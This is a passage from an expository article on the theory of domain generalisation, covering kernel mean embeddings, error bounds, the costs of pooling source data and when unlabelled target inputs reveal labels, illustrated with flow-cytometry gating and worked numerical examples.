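# Finite-sample guarantees for predictors on unseen data distributions: what kernel theory of domain generalisation establishes

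## What is domain generalisation, and what does a finite-sample guarantee promise?

Domain generalisation is a machine learning problem in which an algorithm receives labelled data sets from several probability distributions and must produce a rule that predicts well on a further distribution, for which no labels are available. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training examples and later cases follow the same distribution, and most of the theory of prediction error depends on that assumption. Real data often violate it because measurements vary between patients, hospitals and instruments. The theory for this harder problem is newer and less developed, and much of it concerns kernel methods, which build predictors from pairwise similarities between data points.

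### Labelling the cells of a new patient

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) introduces the problem with an example from blood testing. A flow cytometer records physical and chemical attributes of each cell in a patient's blood sample, producing a set of points, one per cell. Before a pathologist can use these data to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes, which are relevant to the diagnosis, from the other cells, which may confuse it. Experts do this by hand, in a process called gating, by drawing lines or polygons on a sequence of two-dimensional scatter plots to exclude the unwanted cells. Automating the work would be useful because a modern laboratory handles dozens of cases a day. The laboratory's archive also holds data from many earlier patients whose cells an expert has already labelled.

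The task is difficult because the clouds differ between patients. Blanchard and colleagues had data from 35 patients, with 10,000 to 100,000 cells each, and lymphocytes made up 10 to 40 per cent of a patient's cells. A boundary that fits one patient may cut through the lymphocytes of the next. But across patients, lymphocytes tend to have low side scatter (a measure of the light that a cell deflects sideways) and high levels of the surface protein CD45. The expert who gates a new patient's cells has no labels either. She uses the shape of the unlabelled cloud and her experience with earlier clouds, and the algorithm has to do roughly the same.

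Let x be the attributes of one cell and y its label. A domain is a joint distribution P of pairs (X, Y), so each patient is a domain. Each P splits into a marginal and a conditional. The marginal P_X is the distribution of the inputs alone, and the conditional, which Blanchard and his co-authors call the posterior, is the distribution of the output given the input. The domains with labels are the source domains, and the new one is the target.

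We can't infer anything about a new patient from earlier ones unless something connects them. Here, the connection is that every domain is drawn from the same distribution over domains, μ, called the meta-distribution. The data come from two-stage sampling. First, N source domains P_1, …, P_N are drawn independently from μ. Then n independent labelled pairs are drawn from each P_i. The target domain is another independent draw from μ, and it yields n inputs whose labels are hidden. The algorithm therefore has access only to a finite sample from each domain, including the target, and not to the underlying distribution.

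Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, extended the 2011 analysis by drawing sample sizes at random, independently of the domain, so that patients may have different numbers of cells. They also analysed a model with weaker assumptions, in which samples are drawn independently from the same distribution but the points within a sample may depend on each other in any way. Equal sample sizes are enough for what follows.

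The algorithm must produce a function of two arguments, f(P_X, x), where P_X describes the new domain and x is the case to be labelled. Equivalently, f maps a marginal distribution to a predictor for that domain. After training, the laboratory can label a new patient's data by giving f the unlabelled data, without retraining.

Several related problems are easily confused with domain generalisation because they have similar data and names. Multi-task learning also has N labelled domains, but it aims only to improve the predictors for those domains, which here are the patients already in the archive. In domain adaptation the target is one fixed domain, and the goal is the lowest error that any predictor could reach on it. When there are several sources and an unlabelled target, the data are the same as in domain generalisation, so the algorithms of either field can be run on the other's problem.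 However, most adaptation methods must be retrained for every target, and their theory needs an explicit link between source and target. One such link is covariate shift, the assumption that the marginals differ while the conditional stays the same. Domain generalisation allows both to change. Learning to learn, the field in which Baxter first proposed a distribution over tasks, also judges a method on a random new domain, but that domain comes with labels. With enough labels, a method can reach the lowest possible error on the new domain, which may be impossible without them at any sample size.

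### Risk on a random new domain

To measure success one needs a loss function ℓ(prediction, y), for example the squared difference between the two. The idealised risk of a rule f is

Risk∞(f) = E_{P∼μ} E_{(X,Y)∼P} [ ℓ( f(P_X, X), Y ) ].

The formula reads from the outside in. Draw a new domain P from μ, draw a pair (X, Y) from P, let f predict from X and the exact marginal P_X, and record the loss. The risk is the average over both draws. The risk is "idealised" because nobody has the exact marginal. In practice f receives the empirical distribution P̂_X, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n unlabelled target inputs, and the corresponding risk is

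Risk_n(f) = E_{P∼μ} E_{(X_1,Y_1),…,(X_n,Y_n)∼P} [ (1/n) Σ_j ℓ( f(P̂_X, X_j), Y_j ) ].

Here the same points both describe the domain and need labels, as with the new patient's cells. Blanchard and colleagues show that Risk_n(f) approaches Risk∞(f) as n grows, for a fixed f that is continuous in both arguments and a loss that is bounded and does not change too steeply.

Both risks are averages over a random new domain, which limits what a bound on them can mean for any one patient. Suppose a rule mislabels 2 per cent of the cells in nineteen patients out of twenty and half of the cells in the twentieth. Its risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044. A rule that mislabels 4.4 per cent of the cells in every patient has the same risk, but a clinic is unlikely to consider the two equally good. Markov's inequality gives a weak bound on how many domains can have a high risk. If the average risk is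 r, at most a fraction r/t of domains can have a risk of t or more. With r = 0.044, at most 8.8 per cent of patients can have at least half their cells mislabelled.

A low risk is not always attainable, since labels can be noisy and the marginal can leave the conditional open. Theorists therefore compare a rule with the best that anyone could do from the same information. The excess risk of f is

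Excess(f) = Risk∞(f) − inf_h Risk∞(h),

where h ranges over all functions of the pair (P_X, x). Under squared loss one can say exactly what the best h is. Let f_P(x) be the mean output at input x in domain P. This is the regression function of P, and no predictor does better in that domain. If several domains share one marginal, a rule that receives only the marginal cannot tell them apart, so the best h predicts the average of their regression functions, weighted by μ. The excess risk of f is then the expected squared distance between f and this average.

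The benchmark for excess risk is the best rule, which can itself predict poorly. Suppose that, among the domains sharing a given marginal, half have f_P(x) = 1 everywhere and the other half have f_P(x) = −1. The best rule predicts 0, so its squared error is at least 1 in every such domain, yet its excess risk is zero. Proving that an algorithm's excess risk is small therefore shows that it uses the available information well, though that information may be too poor for accurate prediction.

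### Gap bounds, consistency and rates

Proofs in this field establish three different kinds of statement, and readers (and sometimes authors) run them together. All of them concern the training error, which is the quantity that one can compute from the source data:

Train(f) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_j ℓ( f(P̂_i, x_ij), y_ij ),

where P̂_i is the empirical marginal of source domain i.

A gap bound controls the distance between training error and risk. For a set F of candidate rules, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the source data that every f in F satisfies |Train(f) − Risk∞(f)| ≤ gap(N, n, δ). The bound must cover every f because the algorithm uses the data to pick its rule, and a bound for one rule fixed in advance would not cover the rule it picks. In the version of Blanchard and colleagues, the gap has the form C/√N + C′/n^(α/2). The constants grow with the size of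 F, and the exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for the most common choice of kernel. Making δ much smaller increases the gap only modestly, because δ enters through the square root of log(1/δ), which rises from 1.7 to 2.6 as δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001. If the training error is 5 per cent and the gap is 3 per cent, the risk is at most 8 per cent, but the bound does not determine whether some other rule could have reached 1 per cent.

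Universal consistency means that the risk of the learned rule converges to the best possible value, inf_h Risk∞(h), as the data grow, for every meta-distribution μ. This generality is attractive, but the guarantee gives no rate of convergence. An algorithm whose excess risk falls like 1/ln ln N, where N is the number of source domains, is consistent, yet its excess risk would still be about 0.38 after a million domains.

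An excess-risk rate supplies the speed. In its simplest form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Excess(f̂) ≤ C·N^(−a) + C′·n^(−b)

for the learned rule f̂ and some positive exponents a and b. Someone who knew the constants could work out from such a bound how many patients the archive must hold. The price is that a rate needs assumptions about μ. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on a single domain, and there it is a classical result that no method converges at one common speed for all distributions. The wider problem cannot be easier.

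The three are connected, and the connection shows where the assumptions come in. Suppose f̂ has the smallest training error in F, and let f_F be the rule in F with the smallest idealised risk. Replace Risk∞(f̂) by Train(f̂), at a cost of at most one gap. Since f̂ minimises the training error, Train(f̂) ≤ Train(f_F). Now replace Train(f_F) by Risk∞(f_F), at the cost of another gap. Subtracting the best possible risk from both sides gives

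Excess(f̂) ≤ 2·gap(N, n, δ) + [ Risk∞(f_F) − inf_h Risk∞(h) ].

The bracketed term is the approximation error, the loss from searching only in F. A consistency proof lets F grow slowly with the amount of data, so that both the gap and the approximation error go to zero. Proving a rate also requires knowing how fast the approximation error shrinks, which no amount of source data can determine without an assumption about how the best rule depends on the marginal.

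Gap bounds and excess-risk rates are finite-sample guarantees because they hold at the N and n one actually has, while universal consistency concerns a limit. Marginal transfer learning, the approach of Blanchard and his co-authors that gives the predictor the marginal as an extra input, had gap bounds and consistency from 2011. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) still described how fast marginal transfer learning converges as an open problem in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*. They offered what they believed to be the first excess-risk rate for domain generalisation, obtained with a different algorithm and under several assumptions.

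### Kernels and the functions they generate

In both approaches, the rules come from a space that a kernel generates. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric, and for any points x_1, …, x_m and any numbers a_1, …, a_m, the sum Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) must not be negative. The standard example is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)) for inputs on a line. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the bandwidth σ is larger.

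With one argument fixed at x, the kernel is a function of the other, written k(·, x). For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centred at x. Weighted sums of the functions k(·, x), written f = Σ_i a_i k(·, x_i), together with the limits of such sums, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. The inner product of two of these functions is ⟨k(·, x), k(·, x′)⟩ = k(x, x′), so the squared norm of f is Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j). The condition on kernels ensures that this sum is never negative.

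The space owes its name to the reproducing property: f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, so that evaluating a function at a point amounts to taking an inner product. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖.

A function with a small norm cannot change much between two inputs that the kernel scores as similar, so the norm measures how wiggly a function is. Gap bounds usually take the set F to be a ball, meaning all functions in the RKHS with norm at most R. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian, are universal, which means that functions in their RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well on a compact set of inputs, though a closer approximation may need a larger norm. A larger R therefore reduces the approximation error but increases the gap.

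Kernel ridge regression is the simplest way to learn in such a space. From n pairs (x_j, y_j) it computes the function that minimises

(1/n) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalises wiggliness, with a strength λ > 0 that the user chooses. The function space may have infinitely many dimensions, but by the representer theorem the minimiser always has the form Σ_j a_j k(·, x_j), so only the n weights a_j need to be found. If K is the matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j), the weights are a = (K + nλI)⁻¹y. With a single data point and a Gaussian kernel, the minimiser is f = y_1 k(·, x_1)/(1 + λ), a bump at x_1 whose height is close to y_1 when λ is near zero and half of y_1 when λ = 1. A larger λ pulls the prediction towards zero but makes it less sensitive to noise in y_1.

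### A distribution as a single function

Ridge regression as just described takes points as inputs. Domain generalisation needs a rule that also takes in a marginal, and for this one has to turn a distribution into something that a kernel method can handle. The kernel mean embedding does so by averaging the bumps:

m_P = E_{X∼P_X} [ k(·, X) ].

The embedding m_P of a marginal P_X is a function in the RKHS, and its estimate from a sample is m̂ = (1/n) Σ_j k(·, x_j). When the kernel is universal, different marginals have different embeddings, so m_P determines P_X.

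An example with three points shows what the object looks like. Take the sample 0, 1, 2 and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. Points at distance 1 have similarity exp(−1/2) = 0.607, points at distance 2 have exp(−2) = 0.135, and points at distance 3 have exp(−4.5) = 0.011. The estimated embedding takes the values

m̂(0) = (1 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.581

m̂(1) = (0.607 + 1 + 0.607)/3 = 0.738

m̂(2) = (0.135 + 0.607 + 1)/3 = 0.581

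m̂(3) = (0.011 + 0.135 + 0.607)/3 = 0.251.

It is a smooth curve that peaks in the middle of the sample and, up to a constant factor, equals a kernel density estimate. Its squared norm is the average of all nine pairwise similarities, (3 + 4 × 0.607 + 2 × 0.135)/9 = 0.633.

Embeddings let us compute a distance between domains. Suppose a second patient has the sample 1, 2, 3, which is the first patient's sample shifted by one unit. The inner product of the two embeddings is again an average of nine similarities, now between points from different samples, and equals 0.523. The squared distance is therefore 0.633 + 0.633 − 2 × 0.523 = 0.22. A third patient with the sample −1, 1, 3 has the same mean as the first but a wider spread. The squared distance between their embeddings is 0.20, so it reflects a difference that comparing means would miss.

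How far is the estimate m̂ from the true embedding m_P? The error is an average of n independent terms, m̂ − m_P = (1/n) Σ_j (k(·, X_j) − m_P), and each term has mean zero. When one expands the squared norm, the cross terms have expectation zero because the points are independent, and n equal terms remain:

E‖m̂ − m_P‖² = (1/n) · ( E[k(X, X)] − ‖m_P‖² ) ≤ B²/n,

where B² is an upper bound on k(x, x). For the Gaussian kernel B² = 1, and the mean squared error is at most 1/n. The number of attributes per cell does not appear in the bound, which is welcome news for clouds in many dimensions.

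With n = 3, the bound allows a typical error of 1/√3 = 0.58, more than the distance of 0.47 between the first two patients above, so three cells are too few to tell those patients apart. With n = 1,000, the number of cells per patient that Blanchard and colleagues kept for training in their 2011 experiment, the typical error is at most 0.032. This error produces the term in n in the gap bound. Replacing m_P with m̂ can change a rule's predictions, but only a little if the rule varies smoothly with the embedding.

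### The number of domains and the sample from each

Every guarantee in this field depends on both the number of source domains, N, and the sample size from each domain, n. N determines how well the data represent the meta-distribution μ, while n determines how accurately they represent each domain. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the two and speak of Nn training examples.

The simplest case already shows why. Fix a rule f, suppose for the moment that it receives exact marginals, and estimate its risk by the average loss over N domains with n labelled points each. Let τ² be the variance of the rule's risk from one domain to another and s² the average variance of the loss within a domain. The variance of the estimate is

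τ²/N + s²/(Nn).

A larger n shrinks only the second term. Ten patients with 100,000 cells each provide a million labelled cells but only ten draws from μ. If the rule's error rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across patients, its average over ten patients has a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 percentage points, however many cells the cytometer counts. Halving that standard error requires forty patients.

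## Why can a predictor trained on pooled source data fail?

The simplest way to use labelled data from several domains is to merge it and train a single predictor f(x) on the result. Pooling needs no unlabelled sample from the target domain. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that most work since 2011 has sought predictors of this form, which take only x as input.

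Pooling is also a strong baseline, and the kernel method of Blanchard and colleagues includes it as a special case. Their kernel compares two cases by multiplying the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the marginals. Setting the second factor to 1 for every pair of domains gives pooling. Setting it to 0 for every pair of different domains gives N separate predictors, one for each patient in the archive and none for a new patient. Values in between share some information among the source domains, as in multi-task learning. In their experiments, these intermediate values always did worse than pooling on new domains.

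### The average domain

If a rule f does not use the marginal, its risk is E_{P∼μ} E_{(X,Y)∼P}[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Since f is the same for every P, drawing P and then (X, Y) is equivalent to drawing (X, Y) once from the μ-weighted mixture of all domains, called the average domain here. Pooling is then ordinary supervised learning on the average domain, except that examples from the same source domain are not independent.

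The gap bound of Blanchard and colleagues covers this case. Let L be the steepest slope of the loss, B₀ the largest loss of the prediction 0, and B² an upper bound on k(x, x). With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the RKHS ball of radius R satisfies

|Train(f) − Risk(f)| ≤ (B₀ + L·R·B) · (√log(1/δ) + 2)/√N.

Squared loss qualifies if the outputs are bounded, because functions in the ball are also bounded. The sample size n does not appear, because the pooled rule ignores the marginal and so does not need to estimate it. With a universal kernel and a ball that grows slowly enough, the risk of the pooled rule therefore converges, as N grows, to the lowest risk that any function of x can reach on the average domain. This holds even if each patient contributes only a few cells.

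(If some domains supply more data than others, and size is related to the kind of domain, merging the raw data gives the larger ones too much weight. Weighting each example in domain i by 1/n_i corrects this.)

### The price under squared loss

On the average domain, the best predictor under squared loss is the mean output at x:

f̄(x) = E[ f_P(x) | X = x ].

The average f̄(x) weights each domain's regression function in proportion to how often that domain produces the input x. Suppose two domains are equally likely under μ and x is nine times as common in the first. Then f̄(x) is 0.9 times the first regression function at x plus 0.1 times the second.

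To find what pooling costs, split its error in two:

Y − f̄(X) = [Y − f_P(X)] + [f_P(X) − f̄(X)].

Now square both sides and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because, within domain P, the mean of Y at X is f_P(X). What remains is

E[(Y − f̄(X))²] = E[(Y − f_P(X))²] + E_X[ Var( f_P(X) | X ) ].

The first term on the right is noise, which even someone who knew the domain could not predict. The second is the error from pooling, which is the variance of f_P(x) across domains at a given x, averaged over x. This term does not depend on N or n, so more data bring the learned rule closer to f̄ without reducing the gap between f̄ and any f_P.

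By the law of total variance, part of this extra error comes from differences between marginals, and the rest comes from differences between domains that have the same marginal. Marginal transfer learning can remove only the first part.

The pooled optimum can also show a trend that exists in no domain. Suppose that in domain A the output is always 1 and the inputs are normal with mean 1 and variance 1, while in domain B the output is always 0 and the inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Within each domain, the output does not depend on the input. If the two domains are equally likely, f̄(x) = 1/(1 + exp(½ − x)), which rises from 0.12 at x = −1.5 to 0.88 at x = 2.5. The pooled predictor uses x as a clue to the domain, but the clue is poor. At x = 0.5 it predicts 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 in either domain. A large unlabelled sample from the target would identify the domain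 and bring the error to zero.

### Three levels of information about the domain

In classification, a disagreement between domains may not increase the error, because only the predicted label counts. Zhu and colleagues give a framework for this case. Each domain P comes with metadata M, which the classifier may use on new data. M can be the marginal P_X, as in the setting of Blanchard and his co-authors, but it can also be an annotator's age or a few words describing an image's style. The framework requires that M hold no information about (X, Y) beyond what P determines.

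The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with given information. There are three of them here:

R_pool = E[ 1 − max_k Pr(Y = k | X) ]

R_DI = E[ 1 − max_k Pr(Y = k | X, M) ]

R_full = E[ 1 − max_k Pr(Y = k | X, P) ].

Let R_pool be the Bayes risk for a classifier with no domain information, R_DI the risk for a domain-informed classifier that also receives metadata M, and R_full the risk for one that receives the domain P itself. Then R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full. The first inequality holds because a classifier that receives M can ignore it. The second holds because adding P to M can't raise the Bayes risk, and M is redundant once P is available, so the resulting risk is R_full. The gap between R_DI and R_full depends on how well the metadata reveal the labelling.

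How large is the gap between R_pool and R_DI? Let f_pool(x) be the best classifier that sees only x, and f_DI(x, m) the best one that also sees the metadata. Define the pointwise margin γ(x, m) as the probability of the most likely label given x and m, minus that of the second most likely. Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues states that

E[ γ(X, M) · 1{f_pool(X) ≠ f_DI(X, M)} ] ≤ R_pool − R_DI ≤ Pr( f_pool(X) ≠ f_DI(X, M) ).

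The proof compares the two classifiers at fixed x and m. If they choose the same label, they are equally likely to be right. If they differ, the informed classifier has chosen the most likely label, so the pooled classifier's chance of being right is at most the probability of the second most likely label. This is lower than the informed classifier's chance by at least γ(x, m) and at most 1. Averaging over X and M gives both bounds. With only two labels, the pooled classifier chooses the second most likely label whenever the classifiers disagree, so the lower bound equals the gap.

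Theorem 1 holds for every distribution, but applying it requires knowing where the classifiers disagree. Theorem 2 replaces this with two numbers. Assume that γ(x, m) ≥ γ for all x and m. Assume also that if one draws an input and then, independently, two values of the metadata from those that occur with that input, the informed classifier assigns the two different labels with probability at least ε. Zhu and colleagues call a problem with γ and ε above zero a case of posterior drift, which is a narrower use of the term than a mere difference in conditionals. For every such problem,

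R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε/2.

For a fixed x, let π be the share of metadata values for which the informed classifier agrees with f_pool(x). For two independent draws of the metadata, the informed classifier's predictions both match f_pool(x), and therefore each other, with probability π². They therefore differ with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). Since 1 − π is the probability that the informed and pooled classifiers disagree at x, on average they disagree with probability at least ε/2. Each disagreement adds at least γ to the loss.

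### A worked example

A pooled classifier can fail when two equally likely domains have the same distribution of inputs but different label probabilities. For example, label 1 might have probability 0.9 at every x in the first domain and 0.1 in the second. Averaged over both domains, this probability is 0.5, so every pooled classifier has risk 0.5, however much data it learns from. If the metadata identify the domain, the informed classifier can predict 1 in the first domain and the other label in the second, which gives it a risk of 0.1.

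The margin is 0.8 everywhere, and the pooled classifier disagrees with the informed one half the time. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees a gap of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the true gap. Two independent draws of the metadata indicate different domains with probability 0.5, so Theorem 2 guarantees a gap of only 0.8 × 0.5/2 = 0.2.

Changing the numbers shows what affects each quantity. The last column of the table gives the increase in squared loss, with labels coded as 1 and 0.

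| Chance of label 1 in each domain | Share of each domain | R_pool | R_DI | Gap | Theorem 2 | Squared-loss price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no gain | 0.023 |

When the second domain is rare, the average gap falls to 0.08 and Theorem 2 is nearly exact, but the pooled classifier is wrong 90 per cent of the time in the rare domain. In the last row, the conditionals differ, but label 1 is the better guess in both domains, so pooling causes no extra errors. It still increases squared loss, because the predicted probability of 0.75 is wrong in both domains.

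Real annotators can disagree at least as sharply. Zhu and colleagues cite the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", from a data set on sentiment about age. Of its five annotators, two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If we treat each annotator as a domain with a fixed opinion, a classifier given only the sentence can match at most two of the five, but one also given the annotator's identity can match all five.

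The margin condition of Theorem 2 is strict. Suppose there are two labels and, within a domain, the probability of label 1 varies continuously with x from below one half to above it. The margin is zero where this probability equals one half. If the inputs cover the whole range, no positive γ satisfies the condition and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee, although pooling may still greatly increase the error. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it uses the average margin instead of the smallest. Both theorems compare the best possible classifiers, so they give a lower bound on the error of pooling but do not guarantee that an informed method trained on few domains will have an error below that bound.

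### Rotated ellipses

The worked example required metadata, but Blanchard and colleagues built a synthetic problem in which the unlabelled inputs are enough. For each domain, they draw an angle between 45 and 135 degrees and rotate a horizontal ellipse about its centre by that angle. They then draw n points uniformly from the ellipse. Points to the left of the major axis get label 1, and points to the right get label −1.

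The marginal determines the labels in this example because the shape of the cloud shows where the major axis lies. A rule that uses the marginal can therefore reach zero error. The mean of the inputs does not help, since every ellipse has the same centre. The rule needs at least the second moments, which describe how the cloud spreads in each direction.

Blanchard and his co-authors trained on 16, 64 or 256 domains, with 8, 16, 32 or 256 points in each, and tested on ten new domains with a million points each. In all twelve combinations, pooling had an error of between 49.1 and 50.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Marginal transfer learning had an error of 36.0 per cent with 16 domains of 8 points. Increasing the number of domains to 256 reduced this only to 31.7 per cent, probably because 8 points give little information about the direction of an ellipse. With 256 points per domain, the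 same increase reduced the error from 23.8 to 1.3 per cent.

The chance-level figures were measured and don't quite follow from the published recipe. The major axis never tilts more than 45 degrees from the vertical, so a point directly to the right of the centre has label −1 in every domain. A fixed rule that labels points by their side of the vertical line through the centre errs only on points between that line and the major axis. These are about 31 per cent of points when the ellipses are five times as long as they are wide, and about 43 per cent when they are twenty times as long. The best pooled rule is at least this good, so it approaches chance only when the ellipses are very thin.

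A smaller example has the numbers 1 to 4 as inputs and four equally likely domains, each uniform on two of those numbers. Every label is 1 in the domains {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and −1 in {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each number appears in one domain labelled 1 and one labelled −1, so every rule based on x alone has an error rate of exactly one half, for any N and n. Yet a domain's marginal distribution over inputs determines the label, and two different unlabelled inputs are enough to identify the domain.

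### When one classifier is best everywhere

Pooling does not increase the risk if a single function of x is the best classifier in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call this the universal Bayes classifier assumption. Under this assumption, the pooled and informed classifiers never disagree, the upper bound in Theorem 1 is zero, and R_pool = R_DI. Even complete knowledge of the domain would not reduce the risk.

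The assumption holds under covariate shift, where the conditional is the same in all domains. It also holds when the domains have no inputs in common. For example, a photograph of a dog and a pencil sketch of one are different inputs, so one function can label both correctly, and the domain can be identified from x alone. Zhu and colleagues offer this as the reason pooling is so hard to beat on the usual image benchmarks. The requirement is stricter under squared loss, where f_P(x) must have the same value in almost every domain in which x occurs, whereas classification requires only the same best label.

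Some studies nevertheless report gains from domain information on problems of this kind. Proposition 2 of Zhu and colleagues explains how this can happen. Their Bayes risks are minimised over all functions, but a real method searches a restricted class. If the class of informed rules contains every pooled rule, for instance because setting the metadata weights to zero recovers each one, then the best informed rule is at least as good as the best pooled rule and can be strictly better. This advantage disappears if the pooled classes grow until they can approximate any classifier, because the best rules of both kinds then reach the same Bayes risk.

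In their example, inputs lie on a line and come from one of two domains. The first domain occurs with probability p, greater than one half, and has x uniform on [0, 2] and the sign of x − 1 as the label. The second has x uniform on [4, 6] and the sign of x − 5 as the label. A rule with several thresholds could label every point correctly from x alone, but a linear classifier has only one. Its best threshold is 1, which mislabels the half of the second domain below 5, for an error of (1 − p)/2, or 20 per cent when p = 0.6. A linear classifier that also receives the domain number m = 1 or 2 can use the sign of x − 4m + 3, which is always right.

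Here the domain information makes up for a lack of flexibility. However, Proposition 2 compares the best rules in the two classes, not the rules an algorithm finds from N source domains. With few domains, the informed class's larger gap between training error and risk can outweigh its advantage.

### Adding domain features to a pooled model

Giving a pooled model features of the domain does not always help, because the model must also be able to use them in the right way. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, prove a lower bound for models that can only add them. (LADDER is their own method, which fits a classifier to each source domain and averages those whose domains most resemble the target.)

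They divide what a model extracts from an input into causal features z, on which the label depends, and style features, which reflect the domain. A number c gives the domain's position on a scale. The true class scores are (β_base + c·β_shift)z, so the weights on the causal features change with the domain. The pooled model computes W_c·z + W_s·(style), with bounded weight matrices. However it chooses them, its excess risk under cross-entropy loss, averaged over domains, is at least

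(κ/2) · Var(c) · ‖Π β_shift Σ^(1/2)‖².

Σ is the covariance matrix of z, and κ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The matrix Π removes any constant added to all class scores, which does not change the predicted probabilities.

The reason is easiest to see with a single causal feature and squared loss. Let the target be (b + cs)z and the model wz + v, where v is any function of style. Assume, as Jiang and colleagues do, that z has mean zero and is independent of both c and style. The cross term then vanishes, and the expected squared error is

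E[(b − w + cs)²] · Var(z) + E[v²] ≥ s² · Var(c) · Var(z).

Equality requires v = 0, so the best additive model does not use style. Its remaining error equals the extra error from pooling derived above, because the variance of (b + cs)z across domains at a given z is s²·Var(c)·z². An offset can only raise or lower all predictions in a domain, but here the slope needs to change between domains.

The bound assumes that z and c are independent, so the causal features must have the same distribution in every domain. This would be hard to defend for the blood samples, where even the proportion of lymphocytes varies between patients. The constant κ can also be tiny, because cross-entropy is nearly flat where a model is confident and correct. Finally, the bound applies to cross-entropy rather than error rates. If b = 2, s = 1 and c is 1 or −1, the slope is 3 in some domains and 1 in others, but the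 score always has the same sign as z. An additive model then predicts the wrong probabilities but still chooses the best label every time.

The bound does not apply to a model that can multiply z by a domain feature. This is one reason it matters that Blanchard and colleagues multiply their kernel on marginals by their kernel on inputs. Adding the two kernels would give only rules of the form g(P_X) + h(x), which have the same defect as the additive model.

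## When do unlabelled inputs reveal how a new domain should be labelled?

A rule that adapts to the input distribution can beat pooling only if that distribution carries information about the labels. In the rotated ellipses example, the input distribution contains all the information needed to choose the labelling. It gives no help when two domains have the same input distribution but different labels. Most real problems fall somewhere between these two cases.

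### The conditional as a function of the marginal

Blanchard and colleagues give a condition under which the marginal is enough. There must be a fixed map F such that, for almost every domain that μ can produce,

P_{Y|X} = F(P_X).

Two domains with the same marginal then have the same conditional. The expert who gates a new patient's cells implicitly assumes this, because she labels the cells by looking only at their unlabelled measurements.

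To state what follows from the condition, let R*(P) be the lowest risk that any function of x can reach in domain P, and let f* be a rule with the lowest idealised risk. Lemma 9 of Blanchard and colleagues states that

Risk∞(f*) ≥ E_{P∼μ}[ R*(P) ],

with equality if the condition holds. In that case f*(P_X, ·) is also a best predictor in almost every single domain, as good as one that somebody with unlimited labels from that domain could build.

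For a given domain P, the rule f*(P_X, ·) is a single function of x, so its risk there is at least R*(P). Averaging over μ gives the inequality. Now suppose that F exists. The marginal P_X then determines F(P_X), and together they determine the joint distribution P. Let f(P_X, ·) be the best predictor for P. Its risk is R*(P) in almost every domain, so its average risk equals the lower bound. Any other rule with the same average risk must also reach R*(P) in almost every domain, because its risk can't fall below R*(P) in some domains to offset a higher risk in others.

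Covariate shift is the special case in which F is constant. The condition holds, but the marginal adds nothing to what pooling can learn.

The lemma requires only that F exist. F does not have to be continuous, let alone linear, although functional regression will require linearity. The lemma would still apply if tiny changes in the marginal could reverse the labels, but no realistic number of source domains would then be enough to learn F.

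### An unknown offset

Suppose several laboratories measure a quantity Z, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of them, and the label is 1 when Z is positive. Each laboratory's device reports X = Z + b, where the offset b varies between laboratories and is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Within a laboratory, the correct rule assigns label 1 when x > b. Since Z has mean 0, b is the mean of P_X, so F exists and sets the threshold at the mean of the inputs.

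The best pooled rule has its threshold at 0 and mislabels 25 per cent of cases. A laboratory with n unlabelled measurements can instead use their sample mean as the threshold, which differs from b by about 1/√n. This rule mislabels a fraction arctan(1/√n)/π of new cases, which is 3.2 per cent for n = 100 and 1.0 per cent for n = 1,000.

All this depends on Z having the same mean everywhere. Suppose the laboratories serve different populations, so that the mean of Z is a, which is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of b. The mean of P_X is now a + b, and a and b cannot be separated using unlabelled data, however much there is. The best rule puts the threshold at (a + b)/2, which amounts to attributing half of the observed mean to the device. Even with the exact marginal, this rule errs on one case in six. The best pooled rule errs on 19.6 per cent, and someone who knew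 b would make no errors. The device works as before, but μ now contains laboratories with the same marginal and different correct thresholds.

### The error that remains

In the worst case, the marginal gives no information about the labels. If two equally likely domains have the same marginal and opposite labels at every input, any rule that uses only (P_X, x) is wrong half the time on average. Every such rule therefore has zero excess risk relative to the best one.

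Even an algorithm that tosses a coin satisfies any excess-risk bound here and is universally consistent. A gap bound is more informative because it concerns the risk itself. With many source domains and a modest RKHS ball, the training error has to stay near one half, so the user can see that the predictor does little better than chance.

How much error remains between the extremes? Take the marginal as the metadata in the framework of Zhu and colleagues, and let f_DI and f_full be the classifiers that attain R_DI (knowing P_X) and R_full (knowing the whole domain P). Let γ̃(x, P) be the margin between the two most likely labels at x in domain P. Their Theorem 3 states that

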